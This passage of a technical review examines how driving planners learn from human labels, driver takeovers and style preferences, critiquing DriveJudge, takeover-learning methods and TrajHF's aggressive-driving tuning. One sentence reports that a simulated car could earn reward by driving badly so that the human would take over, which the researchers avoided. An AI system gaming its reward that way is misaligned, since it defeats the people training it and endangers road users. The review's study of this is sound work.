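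Sun and colleagues reviewed the pairs by hand and removed 304 of the 1,166 test pairs (26%) and 967 of the 4,564 training pairs (21%) because they had no clear answer. In their example, one car creeps forward and the other stays still, and both are safe. Song and colleagues had already discarded pairs they considered too ambiguous, so the two teams disagreed about whether a quarter of the test pairs had a clear answer.

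Removing such pairs has a clear benefit if their labels are arbitrary. If a coin toss decided 26% of the labels, even a perfect judge would score only about 87% on average, and training would reward the model for guessing the toss.

The published results imply that, unless Sun and colleagues also changed some labels, the author had preferred the human path in every test pair they removed. Before the cleaning, the author had preferred the human path in 912 pairs. ADE always picks the human path, and it was right on 70.53% of the 862 pairs that remained, which is 608 pairs. The difference is 304, the same as the number of pairs removed.

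The 304 removed pairs were probably the progress-only pairs in which the author had chosen the slower, human path, since there were exactly 304 of those. The results for EPDMS support this. EPDMS had got all of those pairs wrong, so removing them should raise its accuracy from 41.4% to about 56.0%, close to the 56.5% that Sun and colleagues report. If so, all 199 progress-only pairs in which the author preferred the faster path stayed in the test.

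If so, the faster path is the right answer in every progress-only pair of the cleaned test. The earlier example of the parked van would be such a pair whenever nobody steps out. A preference for slowing down would be removed as unclear, while a preference for keeping speed would be kept as correct. We can't tell from the published figures whether Sun and colleagues' cuts to the training pairs also favoured faster paths.

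The author's labels also appear not to be arbitrary, because another judge could partly reproduce them from written instructions. GPT-5 matched 82% of the progress-only labels when it followed the author's guideline, while always choosing the slower path would have matched 60.4%. Other experts might reject the author's standard, but several people would need to label the same pairs to find out. If they agreed that both paths were acceptable, a developer could record a tie and mark down any judge that strongly preferred one.

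### 33,577 windows of difficult driving

Sun and colleagues also collected their own human judgements. They ran the EPDMS checks on more than 300,000 clips of human driving, each 20 seconds long, and kept segments in which the driver scored badly. They then asked annotators whether the driving followed "reasonable driving practices under the current scene context". The annotators answered yes or no and briefly explained why.

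The annotators labelled 10,732 segments, which Sun and colleagues cut into 33,577 two-second windows. The annotators judged 15.3% of these windows to be failures. In one failure, the driver ran a red light, and in another, the driver crept too close to pedestrians during a right turn. The annotators accepted a driver who crossed a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck.

The 15.3% means that, in these annotators' opinion, low rule scores were usually false alarms. It is not a failure rate for ordinary driving, because Sun and colleagues chose driving that had broken a rule or scored badly. If, for example, 3% of all driving scored low enough to be chosen and the other 97% was entirely reasonable, the failure rate for all driving would be about 0.5%. The real rate could be higher, because the checks may have missed unreasonable driving in clips that scored well.

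Sun and colleagues do not report how many annotators took part or how often they agreed. The recordings come from 25 countries, according to NVIDIA's *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026), but DriveJudge's instructions state that all signs and road markings follow American rules and that vehicles drive on the right. Unless Sun and colleagues used only clips that fit this description, the judge applies the wrong traffic rules to some clips.

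### How a "reasonable" label switches off a rule

DriveJudge scores driving indirectly, by selecting which of seven checks are useful in a scene. It makes this selection from four frames with the planned path drawn on them. The seven are the EPDMS checks, except that there is no traffic-light check and only one comfort check. Ordinary software then runs the selected checks. An unselected check counts as 1 if it is one of the multiplied checks. If it is one of the averaged checks, it is left out of the average along with its weight.

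The annotators never said which checks mattered, so Sun and colleagues derived this from their yes-or-no answers. For each check m in each window, the training target g is:

g = 0 (off) if the annotator answered "reasonable" and the check's score is below τₘ; otherwise g = 1 (on)

The idea is that if a person accepts the driving but a check fails it, the check probably doesn't apply in that scene. The threshold τ is 0.9 for collisions and time to collision, 0.7 for lane keeping and direction, 0.6 for comfort, 0.5 for progress and 0.4 for the drivable area.

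Suppose the driver who crosses the double yellow line to pass the truck scores ½ on the direction check, 0 on lane keeping and 1 on everything else. EPDMS is then ½ × 14/16, or 0.44. According to the Autoware Foundation's documentation of EPDMS, the human filter applies to scores of exactly zero, so it would cancel only the lane-keeping penalty. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, the "reasonable" label switches off both checks, and the score becomes 1.00.

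An "unreasonable" label leaves all seven checks on, but this helps only if one of them detects the fault. A driver who runs a red light smoothly at an empty junction can pass them all. Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds whose scores agreed best with the annotators, reaching 93.8% agreement. If every disagreement were a failure that the checks missed, the checks would have missed about 40% of the failures in the dataset.

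### Results against EPDMS and DriveCritic

Sun and colleagues tested how well each judge separates reasonable from unreasonable driving in 1,083 windows, of which 23.3% were failures. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable window scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 50%. The second test uses the 862 cleaned pairs.

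| Judge | AUC on driving quality | Agreement on cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| ADE | Not applicable | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | Not tested | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, 2 billion parameters | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.9% | 82.8% |

DriveJudge was clearly better than EPDMS at recognising the failures these annotators saw, but the test put EPDMS at a disadvantage. Every window was selected because a human driver had scored badly on the EPDMS checks, so even the reasonable ones tended to have low scores. DriveJudge had also trained on thousands of similar windows with the same kind of label. When Sun and colleagues turned DriveJudge's scores into yes-or-no answers, the larger model was right up to 84.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for answering "reasonable" every time.

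DriveJudge's lead over DriveCritic on the pairs came from further training. After training only on the "reasonable" labels, the smaller DriveJudge agreed with 58.8% of the pair labels, hardly better than EPDMS. GRPO training on the cleaned DriveCritic pairs then raised its agreement to 80.6%. Learning which rule-breaking these annotators would excuse evidently did little to help the model predict which of two acceptable paths the *DriveCritic* author would prefer.

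Sun and colleagues also scored eight versions of existing driving models. Scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 under DriveJudge and from 0.82 to 0.87 under EPDMS. Sun and colleagues conclude that EPDMS underrates modern driving models. However, some of the difference comes from DriveJudge's design, because in training a check is switched off only when it has given a low score. Both methods ranked the eight models in the same order, except for two adjacent models whose DriveJudge scores differed by 0.001.

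### Could a lenient annotator switch off the collision check?

Under the published rule, one annotator's answer can cancel a detected collision. Suppose a driver squeezes past a cyclist, and the software finds that the outlines of the car and the bicycle overlap. The collision and time-to-collision checks both give 0, so EPDMS is 0. If the annotator answers "reasonable", the rule turns off both checks because their scores are below the threshold of 0.9. If the other five checks give 1, EPDMS rises from 0 to 1.00.

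In most recorded driving this is probably harmless. Real collisions are rare, so a failed collision check usually means that the software has placed another road user slightly wrong or drawn it too large. But the model learns from these cases to discount the collision check in similar scenes, many of which are likely to be narrow streets or dense traffic. When DriveJudge later scores a driving model's plan in such a scene, an overlap between the plan and another road user may be a real collision. The EPDMS filter has a similar weakness, but it disregards a plan's failed check only in the scene where the recorded driver also failed it.

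Under DriveJudge's instructions, the two collision checks "should always be critical" when other road users or obstacles are visible. The training targets contradict this whenever an annotator accepts driving that fails one of these checks. GRPO does little to correct this, because both paths in every DriveCritic pair pass the collision check. Switching the check off leaves both scores unchanged, so the model gets the same reward whether the check is on or off.

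A developer could prevent this by keeping the collision check on regardless of the annotator's answer. If driving labelled "reasonable" failed the check, the developer could review the recording to find out whether the software or the annotator was wrong.

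## Drivers who take the wheel: learning from late and unnecessary takeovers

NVIDIA's annotators only watched recordings, whereas a driver who takes over also shows what they want the car to do. Carmakers can collect takeovers from every car that logs them, without paying raters. But the logs rarely include the driver's reason for taking over. They can also show a driver braking too late, or make a sound plan look bad because the driver interrupted it.

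### Why drivers take over

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars had driver assistance that controls steering and speed while the driver supervises. About 60% of the takeovers came with a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a red light or stop sign. Many of these drivers were probably doing something the system could not do, so their takeovers are weak evidence of how well it was driving. When the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, the two sets matched in only 79.4% of cases, which suggests that people cannot always tell what a takeover was for, even with video.

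Many of the remaining takeovers reflect personal preference. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), by Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, most of them at Porsche, separates mandatory takeovers, which the system's limits require, from voluntary ones. In an earlier study of the same speed-control system, the most common reason drivers gave for intervening was personal preference on a clear road. One driver pressed the accelerator four times while the car slowed for two successive speed limits. The driver wanted it to slow down later and more smoothly, but the pedal presses produced a jagged speed profile that would be a poor example for a car to copy.

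Takeovers in real danger often come late. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Part of this delay occurs because brakes need time to remove a difference in speed. A model that copies the whole recording still learns to brake late.

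Schwager and colleagues correct for both problems with simple arithmetic. They stretch each pedal intervention backwards along the road so that it starts earlier:

new position = d − 0.5 × (d_end − d)

Here d is a point in the intervention and d_end is where it ended. If a driver braked from the 100-metre mark to the 160-metre mark, the new braking starts at 70 metres and still ends at 160. The algorithm then averages the result with the system's own speed profile, because drivers tend to over-correct. In a simulator study with 43 regular users of driver assistance, satisfaction rose and interventions became less frequent. The test route contained only situations the system could handle, so the researchers could treat every takeover as voluntary. A carmaker using real logs would first have to separate voluntary takeovers from necessary ones.

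### Proxy Value Propagation: plus one for the driver, minus one for the car

Research on learning from takeovers began mostly in simulators, where a car that learns slowly can't hurt anyone. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025), people trained a simulated car from scratch. A person watched the car drive and pressed a button to take over. While the person drove, the computer recorded what the car would have done, so each moment of the takeover provided two actions for the same situation.

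A value network Q then learns to estimate how good an action is in a given situation. For each moment of a takeover, training reduces this loss:

loss = (Q(human's action) − 1)² + (Q(car's action) + 1)²

The loss is zero when the human's action has a value of +1 and the car's has a value of −1. Most of the drive contains no takeover and so has no labels. The method assigns values there using temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of each action towards γ times the value of the best action in the next situation. With γ at 0.99, an action leading to a situation where the best action has a value of 1 gets a value of 0.99, and the action before that gets about 0.98. The car learns to choose the action with the highest value.

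Peng and colleagues report that giving the car a reward of +1 whenever the human was driving taught it nothing useful in early experiments, because the car could collect the reward by driving badly enough to make the human take over. They therefore did not use this reward.

The human subjects were five college students aged 20 to 30, all with driving licences and video game experience. They were told to step in when the car was in danger, broke a traffic rule, or did something they would not do themselves. The car's action therefore received the same value, −1, whether they stepped in to prevent a crash or only because they would have driven differently.

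In the MetaDrive simulator, training took 40,000 steps, and humans were in control for 37% of them. The car then reached its destination in 85.7% of test drives on new maps. Without temporal-difference learning, that rate fell to 22%. HG-DAgger, an earlier method that only imitates the human's corrections, had a success rate of 4.5%. A standard reinforcement learning method with a hand-written reward reached 70% after a million steps.

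The method does little about late takeovers. The human's action has the highest value, +1, in the situation where the human took over. The update rule therefore gives the car's last action before the takeover a value of about 0.99, even though that action led directly to the situation the human had to correct.

### Predictive Preference Learning: five comparisons from one correction

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, tried to make the human act earlier and to get more out of each correction. Their program predicts the car's path over the next second, assuming it repeats its current action, and draws that path on the screen. The person can take over as soon as the path runs into an obstacle, before the car reaches it.

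Each correction then becomes a set of preference labels:

1. The program records the human's action and the action the car proposed at the same moment.
2. It predicts the next four positions the car would have reached by repeating its own action, a tenth of a second apart.
3. It assumes that the human's action would have been better than the car's in the current position and in all four predicted ones, which makes five comparisons.
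4. Training raises the probability of the human's action and lowers that of the car's, with a loss similar to DPO but without the frozen reference model. It also imitates the human's actions directly.

A person who intervenes early never lets the car reach dangerous positions. Without the predicted positions, the car could learn from the data how to drive in safe positions but not how to recover from dangerous ones.

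Step 3 becomes less plausible the further ahead the program looks. A slight turn of the wheel may be enough to avoid a barrier now but too little 0.4 seconds later, and a swerve round a traffic cone is wrong once the car has passed the cone. Cai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the human's performance and the car's is at most of the order of:

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

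- ε measures how imperfectly training has fitted the comparisons.
- δ_pref measures how far the assumed human actions differ from what the human would really have done in the predicted positions. It grows with the number of predicted positions.
- δ_dist measures how far the positions in the data differ from those the car visits when it drives alone. It shrinks as the program adds predicted positions.

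In MetaDrive, four predicted positions worked best.

Five students with the same profile as in the earlier study took part. After 10,000 steps and 12 minutes of training, the car succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for Proxy Value Propagation after the same number of steps. The humans drove for 2,900 steps instead of 4,900. In a separate test with a trained network in place of the human, the success rate was 81% for the full method, 42% for imitation alone, and 4% for the preference loss alone. The preference loss apparently helped only when combined with imitation.

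Both methods assume that the human's action is correct, and both research teams list this as a limitation. Their subjects also had the task of watching for mistakes, unlike people in a car on their way home.

### TakeAD: pairs from a program that never gets tired

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids human error by having PDM-Lite take over instead of a human driver. PDM-Lite is a rule-based planner that reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator. It runs alongside the driving model and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the model's by more than a set amount.

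The model first learns to imitate these takeovers. It then trains with a variant of DPO on pairs in which the expert's action is preferred to the model's most probable action. Liu and colleagues collected new takeovers from the improved model and repeated both stages. The share of test routes that the model completed on time and without violations rose from 25.4% to 40.8%. PDM-Lite itself completed 83.5%. In a comparison of training methods, imitation alone raised this share to 29.8%, the pairs alone to 33.2%, and the two together to 34.9%.

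These preferences are consistent because they come from fixed rules, but timing is still a problem. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) points out that an early takeover keeps the model from encountering the critical situation, while a late one may leave no room for a correction. It criticises TakeAD's triggers for not checking whether a takeover is necessary and can still succeed.

Preference pairs are harder to justify when they come from real driving logs. When a driver takes over, the car stops following its plan, so the log can't show how that plan would have ended. Labelling the driver's path as the preferred one assumes that the takeover was both necessary and well timed.

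### 11,162 takeovers in three Chinese cities

The November 2026 study *Improving While Deployed* used these doubtful recordings, which came from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai supervised by drivers or safety testers. At each takeover, the car saved data from the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after.

In the raw logs, 35.8% of the problems concerned navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% obstacle avoidance. The rest involved braking, traffic signals and other matters. In one navigation case the car missed a right turn on its route, and in one obstacle case it left too little room for a street cleaner who was entering its path. After removing recordings with missing sensor data or broken trajectories, the researchers had 11,162 segments, about 186 hours. They do not report how many people drove, how many of them were customers, or what share of the takeovers was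 unnecessary.

Ten times a second, the driving model produces 32 possible six-second trajectories and follows the one it rates highest. To improve it, the researchers built a list of alternative trajectories for each moment, trained a second network to score them, and used the best ones as new training targets.

### Moving the correction earlier

Some of the alternatives are the driver's own correction, moved forward in time by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the version shifted by Δ is:

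shifted position at time s = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

This takes the recording from Δ seconds later and shifts it back to start at the car's present position. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the driver will start braking in three seconds. With a shift of one second, braking starts in two seconds and the car stops about 14 metres sooner.

The method discards a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s (18 km/h) or its heading by more than 30 degrees. A path that passes this check may still be impossible or dangerous, because it has been shifted relative to the road. In two of the study's four illustrated cases, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp, some shifted paths left the drivable area.

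The list therefore also contains the model's own 32 plans and three randomly distorted copies of each, stretched or shrunk lengthwise and sideways. With the five shifted corrections and the recorded path, the list has 134 candidates.

### The scorer's two losses

The scoring network sees the scene and the candidates and gives each one a number. It trains on two losses. The matching loss teaches it to prefer ordinary good driving. The researchers find the candidate closest to the recorded path by ADE, leaving out the recorded path itself, and raise its score relative to the others:

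matching loss = −λ × log( exp(s_closest) / Σ exp(s) )

The weight λ is 1 for most moments but 0.1 for those in the six seconds before a takeover, when the recorded path is less reliable.

The takeover loss applies only in those six seconds, and lowers the score of the recorded path:

takeover loss = log( 1 + exp( s_recorded − s_others ) )

Here s_others is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. The loss is 2.13 if the recorded path scores 2 points above that average, 0.69 if the two are equal, and 0.13 if the recorded path scores 2 points below. This loss treats the recorded path as worse than the alternatives in general, without identifying a preferred alternative as TakeAD's pairs do.

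### When a training target changes

After training the scorer, the researchers went back to the recordings and replaced a target only if both of these conditions held:

- The moment lies within six seconds before a takeover.
- The best candidate scores more than 0.1 points above the recorded path.

Everywhere else the model keeps learning from the recorded path, including the driver's path after the takeover. The last step retrains only the parts of the driving model that generate and choose trajectories. The scorer is not installed in the car, so planning takes no longer than before.

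### Success rates in rebuilt traffic

To test the model, the researchers rebuilt 596 scenes from takeovers that they had kept out of training. They used a technique that can render camera images from new positions. The model drove through each scene in closed loop, but other road users followed their recorded paths without reacting. A run succeeded if it passed automatic checks, including checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. The main comparison covers 587 valid scenes. The scene counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

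| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
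| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation of the recordings reduced failures from 171 to 145, and the full method reduced them to 108. So even imperfect takeovers were useful when copied as they were, though direct imitation did slightly worse than the deployed model when another vehicle cut in. That difference was only five scenes, and the difference in obstacle scenes was only one, so both could be chance.

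In one scene, the deployed model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier, at about 3.8 m/s², and slowed almost to a stop.

Changing one part of the method at a time shows where the gain came from. The full method scored 81.48% on the 594 valid scenes used in these tests.

| Shifted corrections | Random distortions per plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s only | 3 | 75.25% |
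| 0.5 to 1.5 s | 3 | 75.93% |
| 0.5 to 2.5 s | 3 | 81.48% |
| 0.5 to 2.5 s | None | 73.23% |
| 0.5 to 2.5 s | 5 | 78.62% |

The two longest shifts produced most of the benefit, which would make sense if many drivers acted about two seconds later than ideal. But the shifts helped little without the random distortions, and too many distortions also lowered the score. The researchers do not report repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

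They also replaced the takeover loss with a pairwise loss, modelled on TakeAD, in which the driver's recorded path was the preferred option. The success rate fell from 81.39% to 76.31%, slightly below the 77.16% achieved with the matching loss alone. On this evidence, treating a real driver's late correction as the preferred answer is worse than using no preference signal.

All the test scenes come from takeovers, so the test cannot show whether the retrained model became worse in routine traffic, for example by braking needlessly. None of the checks the paper names measures whether the car took the turn its driver wanted, although navigation was the most common problem in the logs. The researchers have not reported a road test of the retrained model. They plan to retrain the rest of the network and to generate scenes for very rare dangers, which seldom appear in takeover logs.

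### What happens to a needless takeover

*Improving While Deployed* says that drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan is reasonable. Yet its takeover loss penalizes every path recorded in the six seconds before any takeover. Suppose the car is waiting behind a stopped bus, and an impatient driver takes over and pulls out. The loss penalizes the waiting just as it would penalize driving that was about to hit somebody.

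The label is also inconsistent when the takeover was necessary. A recorded six-second path that starts a tenth of a second before the driver acts consists almost entirely of the driver's own correction, yet the takeover loss lowers its score. Nearly the same path, starting a tenth of a second after the driver acts, is treated as good driving, and the scorer learns to match it at full weight. Lowering the score makes sense if the correction came too late, but it penalises a good correction if the driver acted in time.

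Three features of the method limit the damage. The car's own plans stay among the candidates, so the scorer can still select a plan that waits behind the bus, on a path slightly different from the recorded one. The scorer also learns from the rest of each recording, where the driver left the car in charge. If most drivers let the car wait behind buses, these moments outweigh the few in which a driver lost patience. Finally, the replacement rule leaves most targets unchanged, replacing only 34.39% of them in the six-second windows.

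When the researchers dropped both conditions and replaced a target whenever another candidate scored higher while the car was driving itself, the rate rose to 77.87% and success fell from 81.39% to 79.36%. Replacing targets more selectively therefore helped, but only slightly. The margin of 0.1 is a weak filter in itself, because on the scale of the matching loss it corresponds to odds of about 1.1 to 1 in favour of the new target.

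The replacement rates come from only ten training batches. If training draws moments evenly from the recordings, these batches contain roughly 190 moments from the six-second windows, so each rate could easily be off by six or seven percentage points.

None of these features identifies a needless takeover. In the bus example, the scorer could also pick the driver's manoeuvre shifted two seconds earlier, and the car would learn to pull out sooner. Even if the scorer keeps the car's plan, the model still learns to pass the bus from the recording after the takeover. The researchers tested the scorer on 15,202 moments of expert driving without takeovers. Adding the takeover loss brought its choices closer to the experts' paths, which is good evidence that the loss did not make it worse at scoring normal driving. They did not test it on takeovers that people had labelled necessary or needless.

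Schwager and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural networks learned to separate mandatory from voluntary takeovers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends recording what triggered each takeover, what the system proposed, what the human did instead and how it ended. It also notes that withdrawing from danger teaches a different lesson from demonstrating how to complete a task. Asking the driver a question after the drive, such as "Was that for safety?", would give the developer a label that later scoring cannot recover with certainty.

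### Dangers the driver missed

Drivers can only correct what they notice, but all the methods above that use human takeovers draw conclusions from the moments when nobody intervened. *Improving While Deployed* treats normal automated driving as behaviour to match. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), which applies Proxy Value Propagation to a delivery robot and a four-legged robot, treats actions that nobody interrupts as compatible with human wishes.

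Peng and colleagues' theory of Proxy Value Propagation shows what this assumption costs. They proved a limit on how often the supervised car does something the human would not want during training, with later moments counting for less:

violations ≤ (κ + ε × ψ) / (1 − γ)

- κ is the rate at which the car does something wrong and the human fails to step in.
- ε is the rate at which the human's own actions are wrong.
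- ψ is the share of time for which the human is in control.

As the car improves and people take over less, ψ falls and the human's own mistakes matter less, but missed dangers keep their full weight. They may also become more common, because drivers who come to trust the car are likely to watch it less closely. *Physical AI* notes that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement if failures increase. This applies to any fleet that learns from its customers, including Tesla's.

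In the parked van example, a driver has a reason to take over only on the rare pass when somebody steps out. If the driver brakes when the pedestrian appears, the log contains a valuable record. Shifting the braking 2.5 seconds earlier could place it before the pedestrian was visible. The model would then have to link the braking to the van, and could learn to slow down whenever it passes one. But in other scenes the same shift can teach a car to brake for no visible reason, so the scorer has to distinguish useful shifts from harmful ones.

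If the pedestrian steps back just in time and the driver never notices, there is no takeover. A developer could look for such near-misses by searching all driving data for moments with a very short time to collision. In the Chinese fleet, however, takeovers triggered these recordings, so they would include an unnoticed near-miss only if it happened within 30 seconds of a takeover.

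## Li Auto's training on driving styles: when the preference is for aggressive driving

Takeovers that reflect a driver's taste can help a developer teach a car a driving style. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used such takeovers to find recordings of aggressive driving, then trained a planner to drive that way. Most of the team worked at Li Auto, and they called the method TrajHF. An impatient driver who pulls out from behind a stopped bus adds error to a dataset meant to make cars safer, but TrajHF could use that driver as an example to imitate.

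### How takeovers became style labels

Li and colleagues first had people label driving styles by hand, but this was inefficient. Most moments in a drive show no particular style, so the team looked for situations in which one becomes visible, such as overtaking by way of the opposite lane. They worked in three steps:

1. They sorted takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative". With these classes they could write rules or train models to search a large archive of driving for similar situations.
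2. Software marked the key frames, in which the car makes a significant change of speed or direction.
3. People checked a random sample of the marked frames and could revise the definitions.

The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips, all of aggressive driving, and 3,835 of them were used for training. The paper does not report how many drivers and inspectors took part, or how many labels the inspectors rejected.

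### A reward for driving like the aggressive driver

The planner is a diffusion model that refines random noise into a four-second trajectory in ten steps, so different noise leads to different trajectories. It first learned ordinary driving from up to six million samples.

The team then fine-tuned it with GRPO. For each aggressive clip, the planner generates eight trajectories, and each earns a reward for staying close to the path the driver took:

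reward = −0.5 × D_average − 0.5 × D_end

D_average measures the distance between the two paths over the whole four seconds, and D_end measures the distance between their end points. Both penalties grow quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones.

Suppose the driver overtook a cyclist, and two of the eight trajectories also overtake while six stay behind. If the two overtaking trajectories earn the same reward and the other six all earn the same lower reward, GRPO gives each overtaking trajectory an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, however small the difference in reward. Training then makes overtaking more likely in such scenes.

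The paper's theory assumes that people rank trajectories, but the training uses no rankings and no reward model. Human judgement affects the training only through the choice of clips. The reward has no term for collisions, so an overtaking path 30 centimetres closer to the cyclist than the driver's own path gets nearly the full reward.

### What the imitation term protects

Training on a few thousand clips could make the planner worse in ordinary traffic. TrajHF therefore adds a second loss:

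total loss = GRPO loss + α × imitation loss

A frozen copy of the planner from before fine-tuning generates trajectories, and the imitation loss rises when the new planner becomes less likely to produce them. This helps preserve the earlier planner's behaviour, good or bad, but adds no safety check.

In the main experiment α was 0.001, and the imitation loss had little visible effect. On aggressive test clips, the planner's average error was 1.124 metres with it and 1.130 metres without it, and the variety of its trajectories was almost the same. The team did not report this comparison for ordinary driving, where the loss is supposed to help.

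They did test the fine-tuned planner on both kinds of clip:

| Distance from the human path | Ordinary clips, before | Ordinary clips, after | Aggressive clips, before | Aggressive clips, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all trajectories | 1.04 m | 0.91 m | 1.49 m | 1.12 m |
| Closest trajectory | 0.37 m | 0.58 m | 0.77 m | 0.88 m |

The average trajectory moved closer to the human path even on ordinary clips, whereas supervised training on the same aggressive data raised the error on those clips to 1.23 metres. But the closest trajectory moved further from the human path on both kinds of clip, because the fine-tuned planner proposes a narrower range of options. When the planner is in use, software rejects unsuitable trajectories by criteria that the paper does not define. The narrower range could matter for safety because the software cannot select a plan that waits behind the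 cyclist if every proposal overtakes.

### How far the driving shifted

Distance from the human path does not show whether a car overtook, so the team also had five professional annotators, who regularly label driving styles, compare plans from the original and fine-tuned planners in 199 clips. Without knowing which planner had produced which plan, they chose the better match to the required style. The researchers had picked clips in which the original planner strayed from that style. The fine-tuned planner was at least as good a match as the original in 75.2% of cases, compared with 65.3% for supervised training.

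"At least as good" includes ties, so a planner identical to the original would have scored 100%. The 75.2% is therefore a poor measure of the size of the shift. The annotators found the original planner closer to the aggressive style in about a quarter of cases, even though the researchers had chosen clips where it did badly.

Three illustrated scenes show the change more clearly. In one, a parked vehicle and vulnerable road users (people such as pedestrians and cyclists) are ahead, and another vehicle is in the oncoming lane. The original planner tended to stay behind the vulnerable road users, while the fine-tuned one used the oncoming lane to go round them. In another, the fine-tuned planner passed a vulnerable road user much faster than the original did. In the third, it overtook a slow vehicle.

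All of these results concern aggressive driving. The paper reports no shift towards defensive driving, although it presents TrajHF as a method for diverse preferences.

### Whose score is 93.95?

The paper's abstract reports a PDMS of 93.95 for TrajHF on NAVSIM. PDMS, the predecessor of EPDMS, does not cover traffic lights, driving direction or lane keeping, according to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026).

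The score is for the base planner, which was trained without Li Auto data and selected from 100 trajectories per scene. Li and colleagues report no PDMS for the planner they tuned on aggressive driving, and no collision, drivable-area or time-to-collision score, so the paper does not show how this tuning affected safety. In their conclusion, they nevertheless cite the NAVSIM result as evidence that TrajHF preserves "key motion planning constraints".

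Even the base planner scored higher on progress than human drivers, with 90.4 against the 87.5 listed for humans in *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (2026). It scored slightly lower than humans on avoiding collisions (99.3 against 100) and staying within the drivable area (97.5 against 100).

A high PDMS would have been only partial evidence that the fine-tuned planner was safe. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), adding a second, more aggressive target trajectory in training raised a planner's PDMS from 90.0 to 90.6, but lowered the EPDMS from 39.4 to 37.8 on disturbed scenes from NAVSIM v2, which require more caution.

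### A style for each driver

An average driving style may suit nobody, which is the argument for personal styles. Li and colleagues describe recorded driving as a mixture of styles, and a planner trained on the whole mixture mostly follows the most common one. In the earlier cyclist example, cars with personal styles would pass for the 60% of people who prefer passing and wait for the 40% who prefer waiting.

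TrajHF would still give the same planner to everyone who chose "aggressive". *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a planner to individuals. Thirty drivers filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits, then drove 20 simulated scenarios with a steering wheel and pedals. One network turns the questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a stretch of driving. Training makes the two lists similar if they come from the same person and different if they do not.

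The planner receives the numbers from the questionnaire and learns to adjust its usual speed and steering. Training with GRPO rewards adjustments that bring its actions closer to the driver's own. Wang and colleagues report that people could recognise each driver's style in the planner's driving. But those drivers may not want a car that drives as they do, since the students in Basu and colleagues' simulator preferred, on average, to be driven more defensively than they drove.

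### What counts as aggressive

Researchers use "aggressive" for different kinds of driving. In TrajHF, the main sign of aggressive driving is overtaking, such as passing a cyclist instead of following. *D³-MoE* (2026) creates aggressive examples by speeding up recorded human driving by 5% to 25%, within the posted speed limit.

Other projects ask people to drive aggressively. For *PersonaDrive* (2026), 15 people in a simulator had to drive as fast as possible without crashing, tailgate other cars and cut off merging ones. They averaged 17.5 mph, compared with 9.8 mph when told to drive conservatively. *STAGE* (2026), which places style on a scale from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive), also used a simulator because of the danger on real roads. These data reflect the researchers' idea of aggression at least as much as the participants' own preferences.

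Software often labels recordings of real traffic. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 30,000 scenes from Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. Each scene got one label from a set of rules, which classed a sudden lane change close in front of another car as aggressive, and a second from a vision-language model that processed the video. The scene counted as aggressive if either label was "aggressive", but as conservative only if both were "conservative". All other scenes counted as normal, and people reviewed some borderline cases.

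Hao and colleagues chose this rule because each source caught aggressive driving that the other missed, while the VLM often confused conservative with normal driving. The rule also lets more errors into the aggressive group, because a label from either source is enough. If each source independently mislabels 5% of normal scenes as aggressive, 9.75% of normal scenes end up in the aggressive group. The same error rate for "conservative", which needs both sources to agree, would misplace only 0.25%. A car trained on these labels would have cleaner examples of conservative driving than of aggressive driving. *Driving with A Thousand Faces* (2026) rejects such coarse categories, arguing that people's driving varies continuously from one situation to another.

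In *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) define style more strictly, as a pattern in a car's motion that stays stable for one driver under comparable conditions. They collected 975 hours of everyday driving and divided the periods when the car was moving into 60-second windows. Software labels each window by comparing it with others from the same kind of situation. A window is labelled "large headway" if its typical time gap to the car ahead is in the largest fifth, and "close following" if the gap is in the smallest fifth.

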